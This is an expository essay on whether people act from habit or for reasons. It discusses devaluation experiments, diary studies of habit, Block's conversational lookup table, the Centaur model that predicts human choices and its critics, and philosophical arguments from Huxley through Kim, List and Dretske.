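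David Luque and colleagues got a similar result by changing the value of outcomes. After three days' training, people could choose the response they now had reason to make, but when they had only half a second, they were slower if they had to abandon a well-practised response. This delay disappeared when they had four seconds. A 2025 study, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, found that heavily trained people favoured their practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

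These are the best laboratory demonstrations that practice creates stimulus-response links in people, because the effects grow with training, as they should if the theory is right. They may also explain why Tricomi's task so rarely reveals habits. People did the task at their own pace, so anyone who started to reach for the wrong key had plenty of time to stop.

The type of response may also matter. Yue Du and Adrian Haith argue that practice makes the choice of a particular movement habitual much more readily than the decision to move at all. If they are right, Nora may keep moving her thumb to where an app used to be, even though she can easily leave the phone alone. In most devaluation experiments, people only have to stop responding, and practice may weaken that kind of control the least.

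Another possibility is that the laboratory is a poor place to form habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) therefore put a game on people's own phones. Players could open it at any time, land a spaceship and dig for gold, which they could exchange for real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold and paid fifteen about a third of the time. After three days for some players and ten for others, a message in the game said that the warehouse was full, so further visits that day would cost gold and earn nothing.

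On the day the gold became worthless, visits fell by about 88 per cent among people with short training and by 77 and 72 per cent in two groups with long training, according to a statistical model. This is the best evidence so far that practice can weaken people's response to devaluation when nobody is hurrying them. But it isn't secure, because average scores for how far each person had adjusted were almost the same after short and long training. Even the groups with the most practice gave up nearly three-quarters of their visits.

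### What people report about ordinary days

*Habits: A Repeat Performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) estimates that people repeat about 45 per cent of their everyday behaviours in the same location almost every day. The estimate comes from studies like *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), in which people recorded every hour what they were doing and thinking. That study counted a behaviour as habitual if the person did it almost daily in a stable setting. People were often thinking about something else during habitual behaviour, but tended to think about what they were doing when it was less routine.

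This is good evidence of repetition but weaker evidence of habit. Nora goes to the same platform every weekday because her train leaves from there. If she heard an announcement that the train had moved to another platform, she would probably go there instead.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked about habit more directly. Six times a day for a week, they asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing at that moment, whether they had started it out of habit, whether they were carrying it out habitually, and whether they intended to do it. *Life on autopilot*, a news report on the study, puts the total at 3,755 responses, about 85 per cent of the number possible.

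An action can be habitual in how it starts, in how it is carried out, or in both. Nora may think hard about whether to visit her sister, then drive there without thinking about the pedals. She may also put on her running shoes out of habit at six o'clock on a Tuesday, then have to push herself through every kilometre. Rebar and colleagues found that people started 65 per cent of behaviours out of habit and carried out 88 per cent habitually, while 76 per cent matched their intentions. Exercise was more likely than other behaviour to be started out of habit, but less likely to be carried out habitually.

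The University of Surrey's press release, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46 per cent of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with people's intentions. The headline is misleading, because most of what habit triggered was also something people meant to do. Habit triggered 65 per cent of behaviours in total, which leaves 19 per cent that didn't match an intention. Even these need not have gone against what people wanted, since someone can scratch an ear without intending anything about it.

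The release also suggests that people form habits that serve their goals and disrupt those that don't. This may be true, but the 46 per cent of behaviours that were both habitual and intended is not evidence for it. Overall, 65 per cent of behaviours started from habit and 76 per cent were intended. If habit and intention were unrelated, we would expect about 49 per cent of behaviours to be both, which is slightly more than the actual figure.

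The percentages are closer to shares of people's time than shares of their actions, because a message sent at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a three-hour shift than during a three-second glance at a phone. If brief actions are more habitual than long ones, habit starts more than 65 per cent of actions, and if they are less habitual, it starts fewer.

### Can people tell?

A bigger difficulty is that these figures rely on people's own judgement. To answer correctly, people have to know whether a cue made them act without deciding to, which is easy to miss because it takes no thought. If they started an hour ago, they may also have to guess. Some people probably say they do something "out of habit" when they mean only that they do it a lot.

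Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested how well people recognise their habits in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*. One of their studies followed 112 American students who drank coffee. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, the students said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in getting them to drink it. The researchers then recorded the students' tiredness and coffee drinking every two hours for a week, and found that habit influenced their coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

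The students may have been less wrong than this suggests. Someone who enjoys coffee with breakfast will drink it whether or not they are tired, and this would look like a habit even if they would stop as soon as they no longer enjoyed it.

Mazar and Wood's other study avoids this problem because the researchers assigned what each person practised. They had 809 people online recall a happy, sad or neutral memory and press keys repeatedly with the left or right hand, then asked whether they would do extra trials to help with the research. People who had practised most with the key that now meant "no" were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. Yet people explained their answers mostly by their mood, which had much less influence. They made the same mistake when explaining other people's answers and when paid to be accurate.

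So a cue and a practised movement can affect an answer that people think expresses how they feel. The stakes were low, and practice only made refusal more likely, but this is a real example of what Gurdjieff complained about. It also means people may have under-reported habit to Rebar and colleagues. They may not have, though, because Rebar's team asked directly about habit, while Mazar and Wood's participants had to weigh it against feelings, which offered a more appealing explanation.

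The closest everyday equivalent of a devaluation test doesn't rely on people's explanations. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which David Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, even though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. They had years of practice in the same setting, a film to watch and no reason to hurry. But when people had to eat with their non-dominant hand, even those with strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn. The awkward movement was enough to make them notice what they were eating, or at least to let their dislike affect how much they ate.

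### Why both results can be right

In a devaluation experiment, something people have practised suddenly stops being worth doing, which is fairly unusual in daily life. Nora usually wants the tea, so she switches on the kettle whether she is acting out of habit or making a decision. If she tells a researcher that she did it out of habit, she may be right, even if she would have left the kettle alone had she known the milk had gone sour.

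The surveys measure what starts an action, while the experiments mostly test what can stop it. In *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, Wood and Neal (2007) argue that a familiar setting activates a habitual response directly, without a goal in between. Even if that is true of two-thirds of what people do, they might still be able to interrupt nearly all of those actions within a second or two of having a reason to. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) likewise describe habits and goals as separate systems that interact.

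The experiments probably overstate how readily people interrupt their habits. Participants have little else to think about, have practised for days rather than years, and have usually just read a message about what has changed. At home, Nora may be tired or talking to someone, and no message tells her that she no longer enjoys what she is doing. The popcorn study suggests that people in such conditions can keep following long-standing habits even when nothing prevents them from stopping.

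This evidence gives some support to the claim that a cue simply sets off a movement, but only for part of what people do. The claim fits errors made under time pressure, cinema-goers eating stale popcorn and perhaps some of the 19 per cent of behaviour that started from habit without matching an intention, but it fits the students in Málaga badly. After three days of pressing a key for gold, most of them largely stopped because of a sentence about money, before they had lost any. It is hard to explain why they stopped without mentioning that they wanted the money, which counts against Gurdjieff's claim that people do not really desire anything.

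A defender of the automaton thesis can reply that the sentence on the screen was also an outside influence, and that the students did not choose to care about money. That reply would work equally well if the students had planned every press, so anyone who relies on it gives up the more alarming claim that what goes on inside people is too simple to count as deciding.

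## What it shows when a model predicts what people do

Programs can now predict fairly well what people will do from a record of what happened to them and how they responded. This doesn't establish that people run on stored responses, though someone who holds that view might cite it as support. A model can fit people's behaviour even if people produce that behaviour in a completely different way. It is much easier to show that a model fits than to show that people work the way it does, and one kind of model fits everybody's behaviour.

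### A table that fits anyone

Suppose someone records what Nora did at each moment today, alongside everything that had happened to her up to then. This table of histories and responses would fit her day perfectly whether she planned every step, acted purely from habit or rolled dice. It can't list two different responses to the same history, because no two moments have the same history. Anyone can draw up such a table for any finite stretch of behaviour, so its existence isn't evidence of how Nora works, and it doesn't predict what she will do tomorrow.

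A larger table would list what Nora would say in every conversation she might have. If the other person speaks twenty times and has 1,000 possible remarks to choose from each time, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, complete histories. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the table would need ten billion rows for every atom. Real people have far more than 1,000 remarks to choose from.

Nora's brain has fewer than 10¹⁶ connections between neurons, so she can't be storing a separate response for each row. If she could still say something sensible in most of these conversations, her responses must come from something much more compact. So a claim that people work in a certain way has content only if it comes with a compact model that still predicts well when conditions change. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is such a claim, since it covers many experiments with a few numbers and some experiments with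 rats have proved it wrong. Changing the conditions matters because models that work in different ways often make the same predictions until then. For example, the stored-value and planning models both predicted that Nora would go to the drinks machine every morning, and their predictions differed only after the lemonade went off.

A compact model need not be an associative one. A grammar is compact too.

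### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that it would matter if such a table did exist and a machine used it to talk. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. That idea grew out of Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all.

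Block imagines the huge but finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A team of clever programmers keeps only those in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps by asking what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second line. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

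He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only processes like this one, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours.

Block also argues that a table could run a robot. Senses with limited resolution can receive only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs. This robot would pass the tests for goal-directed action. Like the students in Málaga, it would stop pressing a key for gold after reading that gold had lost its value, because the programmers would have listed that response. Those tests are good evidence of goals in students and rats only because we have independent reasons to think that neither contains such a table.

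One objection to Block is that, by his reasoning, every intelligent machine would only display the intelligence of its makers. He answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. The machine in his example has no such methods and only repeats its programmers' answers.

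Others may suspect that Block has just changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn that he is copying, we stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence, without changing what we mean by the word.

Another reply is that nobody could build the machine, because no real machine could store enough rows. This doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is and needed only an imaginable case. But it limits what follows from his argument. Anything real that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing it some other way, so its conversation is still good evidence of what goes on inside it.

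The most important reply here is to ask what Block would say if people turned out to work like his machine. Ouspensky suggests something similar when he compares memory to phonograph rolls. Block admits he isn't sure. He says that if "intelligent" refers to whatever process goes on in people, he would have to call the machine intelligent too. But he thinks common sense and psychology both show that people don't work this way, and the size of the table strongly supports him.

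### Centaur

A model that fits on one computer and predicts what thousands of people do would be better evidence than a table. In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They had compiled Psych-101, a collection of English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. A typical transcript describes a game with two slot machines, then lists which machine the person chose each time and how many points they won.

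The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on these transcripts. The training adjusted a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original model's size, to improve its predictions of people's choices. They trained it on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on data from the other 10 per cent. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data.

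Each model's score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44 on new participants, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent. The table converts the main scores to probabilities in the same way.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Standard cognitive model |
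|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

The standard models were theories psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, such as choosing between gambles. Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than they did in all but one of the experiments that the team compared. The last row has no standard model because it is unclear how to build one that would generalize from the other experiments.

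Centaur could also produce whole runs of choices when the researchers fed its own earlier choices back into it. In a task that separates model-free from model-based learning, some of its runs looked model-free, some looked model-based and some looked like a mixture, as people's do. In another test, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's moves in economic games, but only 35 per cent of an artificial player's. People also found the artificial player harder to predict.

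These results show that Centaur is much more than a table of past responses. But they don't show that people are run by associations, because a language model that takes a whole transcript as input is not a set of simple links from cue to movement. One of the team's own examples suggests something closer to the opposite.

In that experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, on a measure where lower is better. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that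 people had sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7.

The new model predicted as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it. It describes participants as weighing how many experts favour a product against how reliable those experts are, and both bear on which product is better. Here, trying to explain a successful prediction led the researchers to something that looks a lot like people's reasons.

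### What the predictions depend on

Critics soon asked whether Centaur used information about the tasks at all. It might instead have learned, for example, that people tend to repeat their last choice. Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it could predict well even without important information about the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they removed the instructions. In a second they removed everything except the choices themselves. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, whatever came before or after. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this as an order to choose option A.)

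Centaur still beat the standard cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns. They also found that it predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison.

The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the team trained Centaur to predict what people did, not to obey orders. If a transcript includes an instruction to press J every time, but then shows the person pressing different keys for different trees, a good model should predict that they will keep doing so. Removing the instructions still leaves many clues. The transcript of the tree-planting task, for example, still mentions the points people won or would have won, which makes the aim fairly easy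 to guess. The results with only the choices are harder to explain away, because they show that on some tasks a model can beat the standard theories without any information about what people were choosing between.

A larger follow-up suggests that those tasks are unusual. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. Some were about a hundredth of Centaur's size and predicted new participants as well as Centaur did. The researchers then removed information from 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. Without instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of it. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the figure fell to −12 per cent, which is worse than guessing. With little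 more than past choices left, it was −26 per cent.

So past choices alone were not enough on average, and most of the predictive power came from what participants had seen and been told. The negative figures probably exaggerate this. A model that only lacked information could score zero by guessing evenly, so the strange wording may also have misled the models. These experiments did not test Centaur itself, but 27 experiments are better evidence than four, and they make it hard to defend the claim that such models use only shortcuts.

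Models trained on human choices tend to predict less well as conditions differ more from their training data. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of Oh and Gobet's fourteen models beat the best model that had no training on human choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, and a model designed for the task did better. They also found that Centaur predicted the next choice well from a record of earlier ones but did much worse when it had to generate a whole run of choices. Generating a run is harder because there are no real person's choices to correct the model when it drifts away from human behaviour.

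Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human thinking and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Science (2025) reported that critics pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. These differences are good evidence that Centaur doesn't produce choices as people do, even where it predicts them. Bowers and colleagues add that a model could pass all such tests and still explain nothing. Oh and Gobet largely agree. They recommend using these models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories fall short.

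Binz and his colleagues, who built Centaur, do not seem to have published a reply. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when it published its article. At the launch, Binz said that other researchers needed to validate the model (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). He and his colleagues have since built a dataset 3.5 times as large as Centaur's, described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. This work doesn't answer the critics, but the larger dataset gives researchers a broader range of experiments on which to test such models.

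### Does being predictable remove choice?

Suppose a scientist with a complete description of Nora's brain could predict everything she did. In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that even if her brain were deterministic, her future would still be open from her own point of view.

He starts by assuming that any change in what Nora believes involves a change in her brain. Suppose the scientist predicts the state of her brain at four o'clock, when she will choose between tea and coffee, but doesn't tell her. If she came to believe this prediction, her brain would no longer match the description it was based on, so the prediction could be wrong. The scientist could instead look for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But its correctness would then depend on her believing it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. There is therefore no complete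 prediction that she would be wrong to reject, although onlookers would be wrong to reject the one the scientist kept secret.

This works best for a complete description of Nora's brain, because the description has to change when her beliefs change. It works less well for a prediction like "Nora will have tea", which may come true whether she believes it, rejects it or never hears it.

Even when a prediction fails once she hears it, that isn't enough to make her free. An engineer could wire a lamp to switch on whenever someone types "off" and off whenever someone types "on". Every prediction typed into it would fail, but the lamp doesn't choose anything.

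Predictions of probabilities are also harder to defy. Suppose Nora is contrary, and being told that she has a probability *p* of choosing tea makes her real probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If the scientist announces 0.5625, her real probability will be 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625, so the announcement will be correct. Some correct number always exists if a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in her real probability. To make every possible announcement wrong, she would need to switch abruptly, for example by always having tea when the number is below a half and never having it otherwise. *Fixed points and free will*, a forum post, points out that physics, as we understand it, seems to rule out such abrupt effects. If that is right, someone who knew enough could tell Nora her chances and be correct, however much she wanted to prove them wrong.

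People are often predictable when they are plainly choosing, so it would be odd if Nora's freedom depended on winning this game. If Nora has promised to meet her sister's train, her sister can be almost certain that she will, because she knows that Nora cares about her and keeps her promises. If a random event in Nora's brain occasionally sent her to the wrong station, she would be less predictable but would have no more control over what she did.

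In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) also denies that free will requires unpredictability. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when the Church asked him to take back his criticisms. Daniel Dennett used the case to argue that a choice can be free without alternatives. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Anyone who knew those values could have predicted his answer. Whether people have real alternatives if determinism is true is a further question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict what they will do.

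How predictable someone is matters less than what would change the prediction. If Nora hears that the train has been cancelled, her sister will no longer expect to see her on the platform. Someone who always eats popcorn at the cinema may be just as predictable, but we might still expect them to eat it when it is stale.

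## Whether a mechanism can act for reasons

Suppose scientists could explain every movement Nora makes. They would describe how the sound of an announcement set off impulses in her brain, how these set off others, and how her leg muscles contracted until she stood on platform 4. They would not need to mention that she wanted to meet her sister's train. If her wanting this explained nothing, she was not acting for a reason, however complicated the machinery in her head.

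### Huxley's steam whistle

The biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, argued that what animals feel has no effect on what they do. Anyone who sticks a pin in himself, he said, can confirm that changes in the nervous system cause feelings, but he saw no evidence that feelings cause such changes. He compared an animal's consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing its machinery. He thought the same reasoning applied to people. On his view, a brain state causes a voluntary act, and the feeling of willing the act is only a sign of that state. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism.

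Huxley's evidence came from complicated actions that seemed to go on without consciousness. A doctor named Mesnet had studied a French soldier, F., who had sometimes fallen into a trance since a head wound. Once, while F. was writing a letter on a stack of ten sheets, Mesnet pulled away the top sheet. F. looked slightly surprised and went on writing on the next one. Mesnet kept doing this until F. signed his name at the foot of a fifth sheet that was otherwise blank. F. then read over the empty page, moving his lips, and made corrections where the words would have been.

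Huxley admitted that nobody could prove that F. was unconscious. Even if he was, that wouldn't show that consciousness does nothing when people are awake, just as a car rolling downhill with its engine off doesn't show that the engine does nothing on the way up. F. also behaved very differently from someone who is awake. He corrected words that weren't there, and when Mesnet blew out F.'s match and held another lighted one in front of his eyes, F. didn't try to take it.

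William James replied to the automaton theory in *Are We Automata?* (1879). He argued that a large brain can respond in so many ways that it needs something to steer it, and that consciousness seems well suited to steering because it always selects some things and ignores others. If consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must affect what animals do. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) he added that pleasure mostly goes with what is good for an animal and pain with what harms it. If feelings had no effects, burning could just as well have felt delightful and breathing agonizing, because the animal would have behaved the same way.

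An epiphenomenalist can answer that useless by-products evolve too. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson gave the example of a polar bear's coat, which is heavy only because warm coats are heavy. This explains how consciousness could have evolved without being useful, but not why pleasant feelings go with things that are good for us. The epiphenomenalist has to treat that as luck or as a brute law of nature. James's argument is therefore a good reason to think that feelings have effects, though it doesn't explain how they could if the brain's activity already accounts for every movement.

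### The man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that they could not. His argument covers wants and intentions of every kind, whether or not the person feels them. He imagines a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. The argument runs:

1. Suppose a theory of the nervous system gives sufficient causes for every bodily movement, apart from those due to outside pushes and pulls, and never mentions purposes.
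2. Then the man's earlier brain states were enough to make him move up the ladder exactly as he did.
3. So he would have moved in this way even if he had not wanted his hat.
4. A want causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
5. So his wanting the hat did not cause him to move up the ladder.

Malcolm rejects the reply that both explanations can be true because the explanation by purposes rests on the neural one, as the laws of cooking rest on chemistry. If a man wants his hat and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, he will climb, provided nothing interferes. Malcolm says this is true because of what "want" means. If nothing stood in the man's way and he still stayed on the ground, we would say that he did not really want the hat. A neural law, by contrast, could have turned out to be false. Neuroscientists therefore can neither explain why the principle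 about wanting holds nor disprove it. They could only discover that it never applies to anyone, because nobody has any wants or intentions.

Malcolm argues that if mechanism rules out intentions, nobody can assert that it is true, because asserting something requires uttering a sentence intentionally. Anyone who seems to assert it provides a counterexample. He compares this with saying "I am unconscious", which is false whenever I say it. But somebody else can truthfully say that I am unconscious, whereas no one could truthfully assert mechanism. Nor could anyone have rational grounds for asserting it, since saying something for a reason is also intentional.

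Malcolm did not claim that this proves mechanism false. He thought the universe might have contained only creatures that fitted the theory, none of them able to assert it. The paradox also depends entirely on the earlier steps of the argument. If wants and intentions can exist alongside a full neural explanation, a mechanist can assert mechanism intentionally and for good reasons. Malcolm was unsure whether they can, and he admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

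Alvin Goldman replied the following year. He agreed that a want can cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the want unnecessary. Suppose Nora has £12.40 in her purse and a train ticket costs £10. Having exactly £12.40 is enough for her to afford the ticket, but she still needs to have at least £10. Similarly, the man's brain state may have been enough to send him up the ladder, but perhaps he could not have been in that state without wanting his hat.

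This is a good answer to Malcolm's third step, but it does not show that the want is a cause. An epiphenomenalist can agree that the man would not have climbed without the want. If the same brain state produces both the want and the climbing, then taking away the want means taking away that brain state. In the same way, there would probably have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, even though the barometer's fall did not cause the storm.

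### Why a reason might have to be a cause

Donald Davidson had already given a reason to think that wants are causes. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Nora wants exercise and also wants to see her sister, and she walks to the station. Both wants are reasons for the walk. But she may have walked only because she wanted to see her sister, and would have taken the bus if exercise had been the only benefit. Davidson thought the best explanation of this "because" is that one want caused the walk and the other did not.

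He also answered the argument from meaning. The sentence "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true just because of what it means, but if the cause was a dropped match, the match still started the fire. Whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them, so the link in meaning between wanting and doing does not stop a want from being a cause.

In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett (1973) asks why people so readily assume that a mechanical explanation rules out an explanation by reasons. He imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a sceptical layman suspects he has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both turn out to be wrong. Dennett thinks such examples mislead us because they involve damage and because the mechanical explanation is so short.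 If a scientist gave us twenty detailed volumes on how a healthy man's brain controls his behaviour, we could not conclude that the man had no reasons for anything he did.

Dennett makes the same point with a desk calculator. If someone asks what it will show for 18 times 6, you can multiply the numbers yourself and say 108. If they have just dropped it, you need to look at the parts. You then stop assuming that the calculator works properly, without assuming that it's broken. And if you find that its wiring forces it to show 108, that is no reason to doubt that 108 is the right answer.

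Dennett argues that arguments are causes, since they move the air, then the eardrum, then something deep in the listener's brain. He is replying to people who say that you can argue with a reason but not with a cause. The important difference is whether words have their effect because of what they mean. If you creep up behind someone and shout "flinch, please!", they will flinch, but they would have flinched at any other words. But when Nora's colleague told her that the lemonade had gone off, she stayed away from the drinks machine because of what the words meant.

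Dennett accepts that there is something machine-like about any creature with a finite brain. He describes a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow and goes in to inspect before pulling it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects again, and one wasp did this forty times. (The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre also found a less rigid colony, whose members soon learned to pull the cricket straight in.) Engineers could give the wasp an extra routine for every trick they thought of, but there would always be another trick. He draws only the familiar conclusion that people must be imperfectly rational.

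His argument shows that we can keep explaining people by their reasons after we learn how their brains work. He deliberately leaves aside whether a desire could be a brain state, and he treats ascribing beliefs and desires as a stance we adopt when it gives good predictions. But we can predict an event well from something that doesn't cause it, as when we predict a storm from a falling barometer.

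### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. His best-known argument does not depend on what the man on the ladder would have done without his want. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set it out roughly like this:

1. A person's mental properties cannot differ unless something physical about them differs too.
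2. Mental properties are nevertheless not the same as physical ones, since brains in different physical states can have the same desire.
3. If a bodily movement has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
4. When Nora's desire seems to cause a movement, that sufficient cause is the brain state that underlies the desire.
5. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that depends on it can cause that effect.
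6. So her desire does not cause the movement.

The fifth step is a version of the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a simpler version, that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Philosophers usually make an exception for coincidences, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment. But it would be very odd if everything people did were a coincidence of this kind.

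Kim thought his argument was a reason to reject the second step and reduce mental properties to physical ones, rather than to conclude that desires are powerless. Nora's desire could then cause her movements, because there would be only one property and nothing to exclude. But an octopus or a Martian with a very different nervous system could not share her desire in any simple sense. Kim was willing to say that such creatures have different properties that we call by the same name.

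### Raising an arm to vote

List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle instead. They borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The exclusion principle implies that the crimson caused the peck and the redness did not, since the target's being crimson was enough to make it red and to make the pigeon peck. But the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been scarlet, so the redness made the difference.

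They propose that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and they give two conditions for this. List applies them to someone who raises an arm to vote yes in a committee. If the person had not intended to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down. If the person had the same intention in similar circumstances, the arm would still go up. The table compares the intention with two other things that were true of the person at the time.

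| Possible cause | Without it, would the arm have stayed down? | With it, in similar circumstances, would the arm go up? |
|---|---|---|
| Intending to vote yes | Yes | Yes |
| The exact pattern of firing in the brain | No, a slightly different pattern could have carried the same intention | Yes |
| Being awake | Yes | No, someone can be awake and vote against |

Only the intention passes both tests, because the exact firing pattern is too specific and being awake is not specific enough. For the same reason, we would say Nora could buy her ticket because she had at least £10, rather than because she had exactly £12.40 or had some money.

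There is some evidence that many different patterns of neural firing can correspond to the same intention. Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used the neurons' average firing rate, which many different sequences of firing share. So the exact sequence probably makes little difference to where the monkey reaches, provided the plan is the same.

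Kim could object that this test is about the wrong relation. He held that a cause must produce its effect, which takes more than the effect depending on the cause. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. They point out that it can't just be sufficiency, because taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't what prevents it. Critics also worry that Kim's principle would imply that neurons have no causal powers, since neurons depend on molecules, though Kim denied that it would.

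The result of the difference-making test depends on which circumstances count as similar. List and Menzies assume that if the exact firing pattern had been absent, the person would most likely have had the same intention in a slightly different form. That is plausible for voting, but it need not always hold. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, then redness is not the cause of its pecking. They also prove that when an effect is sensitive to how the brain realises an intention, the intention and its neural realisation can both make a difference. So whether wants cause movements is partly a matter for experiment, and we can't settle it by reflecting on the word "cause". In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account and questions whether the exclusion principle really fails for difference-making.

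The test also doesn't show that purposes explain something neuroscientists would miss. The average firing rate of Andersen's neurons is a neural property too, and it may pass both tests as well as the monkey's intention does. But Nora only needs her wants to be among the things that make a difference to what she does, even if they don't explain her actions better than every neural property does.

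Outcome devaluation comes close to testing whether someone acts for a reason, because it checks whether they keep doing something after they stop wanting the result. Wanting the gold affected what most of the students in Málaga did, while the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn seem to have been moved by something other than wanting it. The same person can pass the test in one case and fail it in another, and a complete map of their brain would not change either result.

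### How learning could give a creature reasons

Even if Nora's desires and beliefs cause her movements, what they are about might play no part in causing them. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, her words have a meaning, but the glass would also have broken if she had sung nonsense. Perhaps beliefs are like this. A brain state might move Nora's hand because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it is about a message might make no difference to the movement.

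Fred Dretske tried to solve this problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and his solution gives association a surprising role. He says a brain state indicates something if, in normal conditions, it occurs only when that thing is present, as smoke indicates fire. Indicating something is not enough for believing it, because beliefs can be false, and if there is no fire then the smoke never indicated one. Dretske thinks an indicator becomes a belief when learning gives it a function.

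A young blue jay that has never encountered a monarch butterfly already has some brain state, C, that occurs when it sees orange wings with black veins. At first, C has no particular effect on how the jay feeds. The jay then catches a monarch, eats it and vomits, because monarchs carry poison from the milkweed they ate as caterpillars. After this, when the jay sees another monarch, C makes it turn away.

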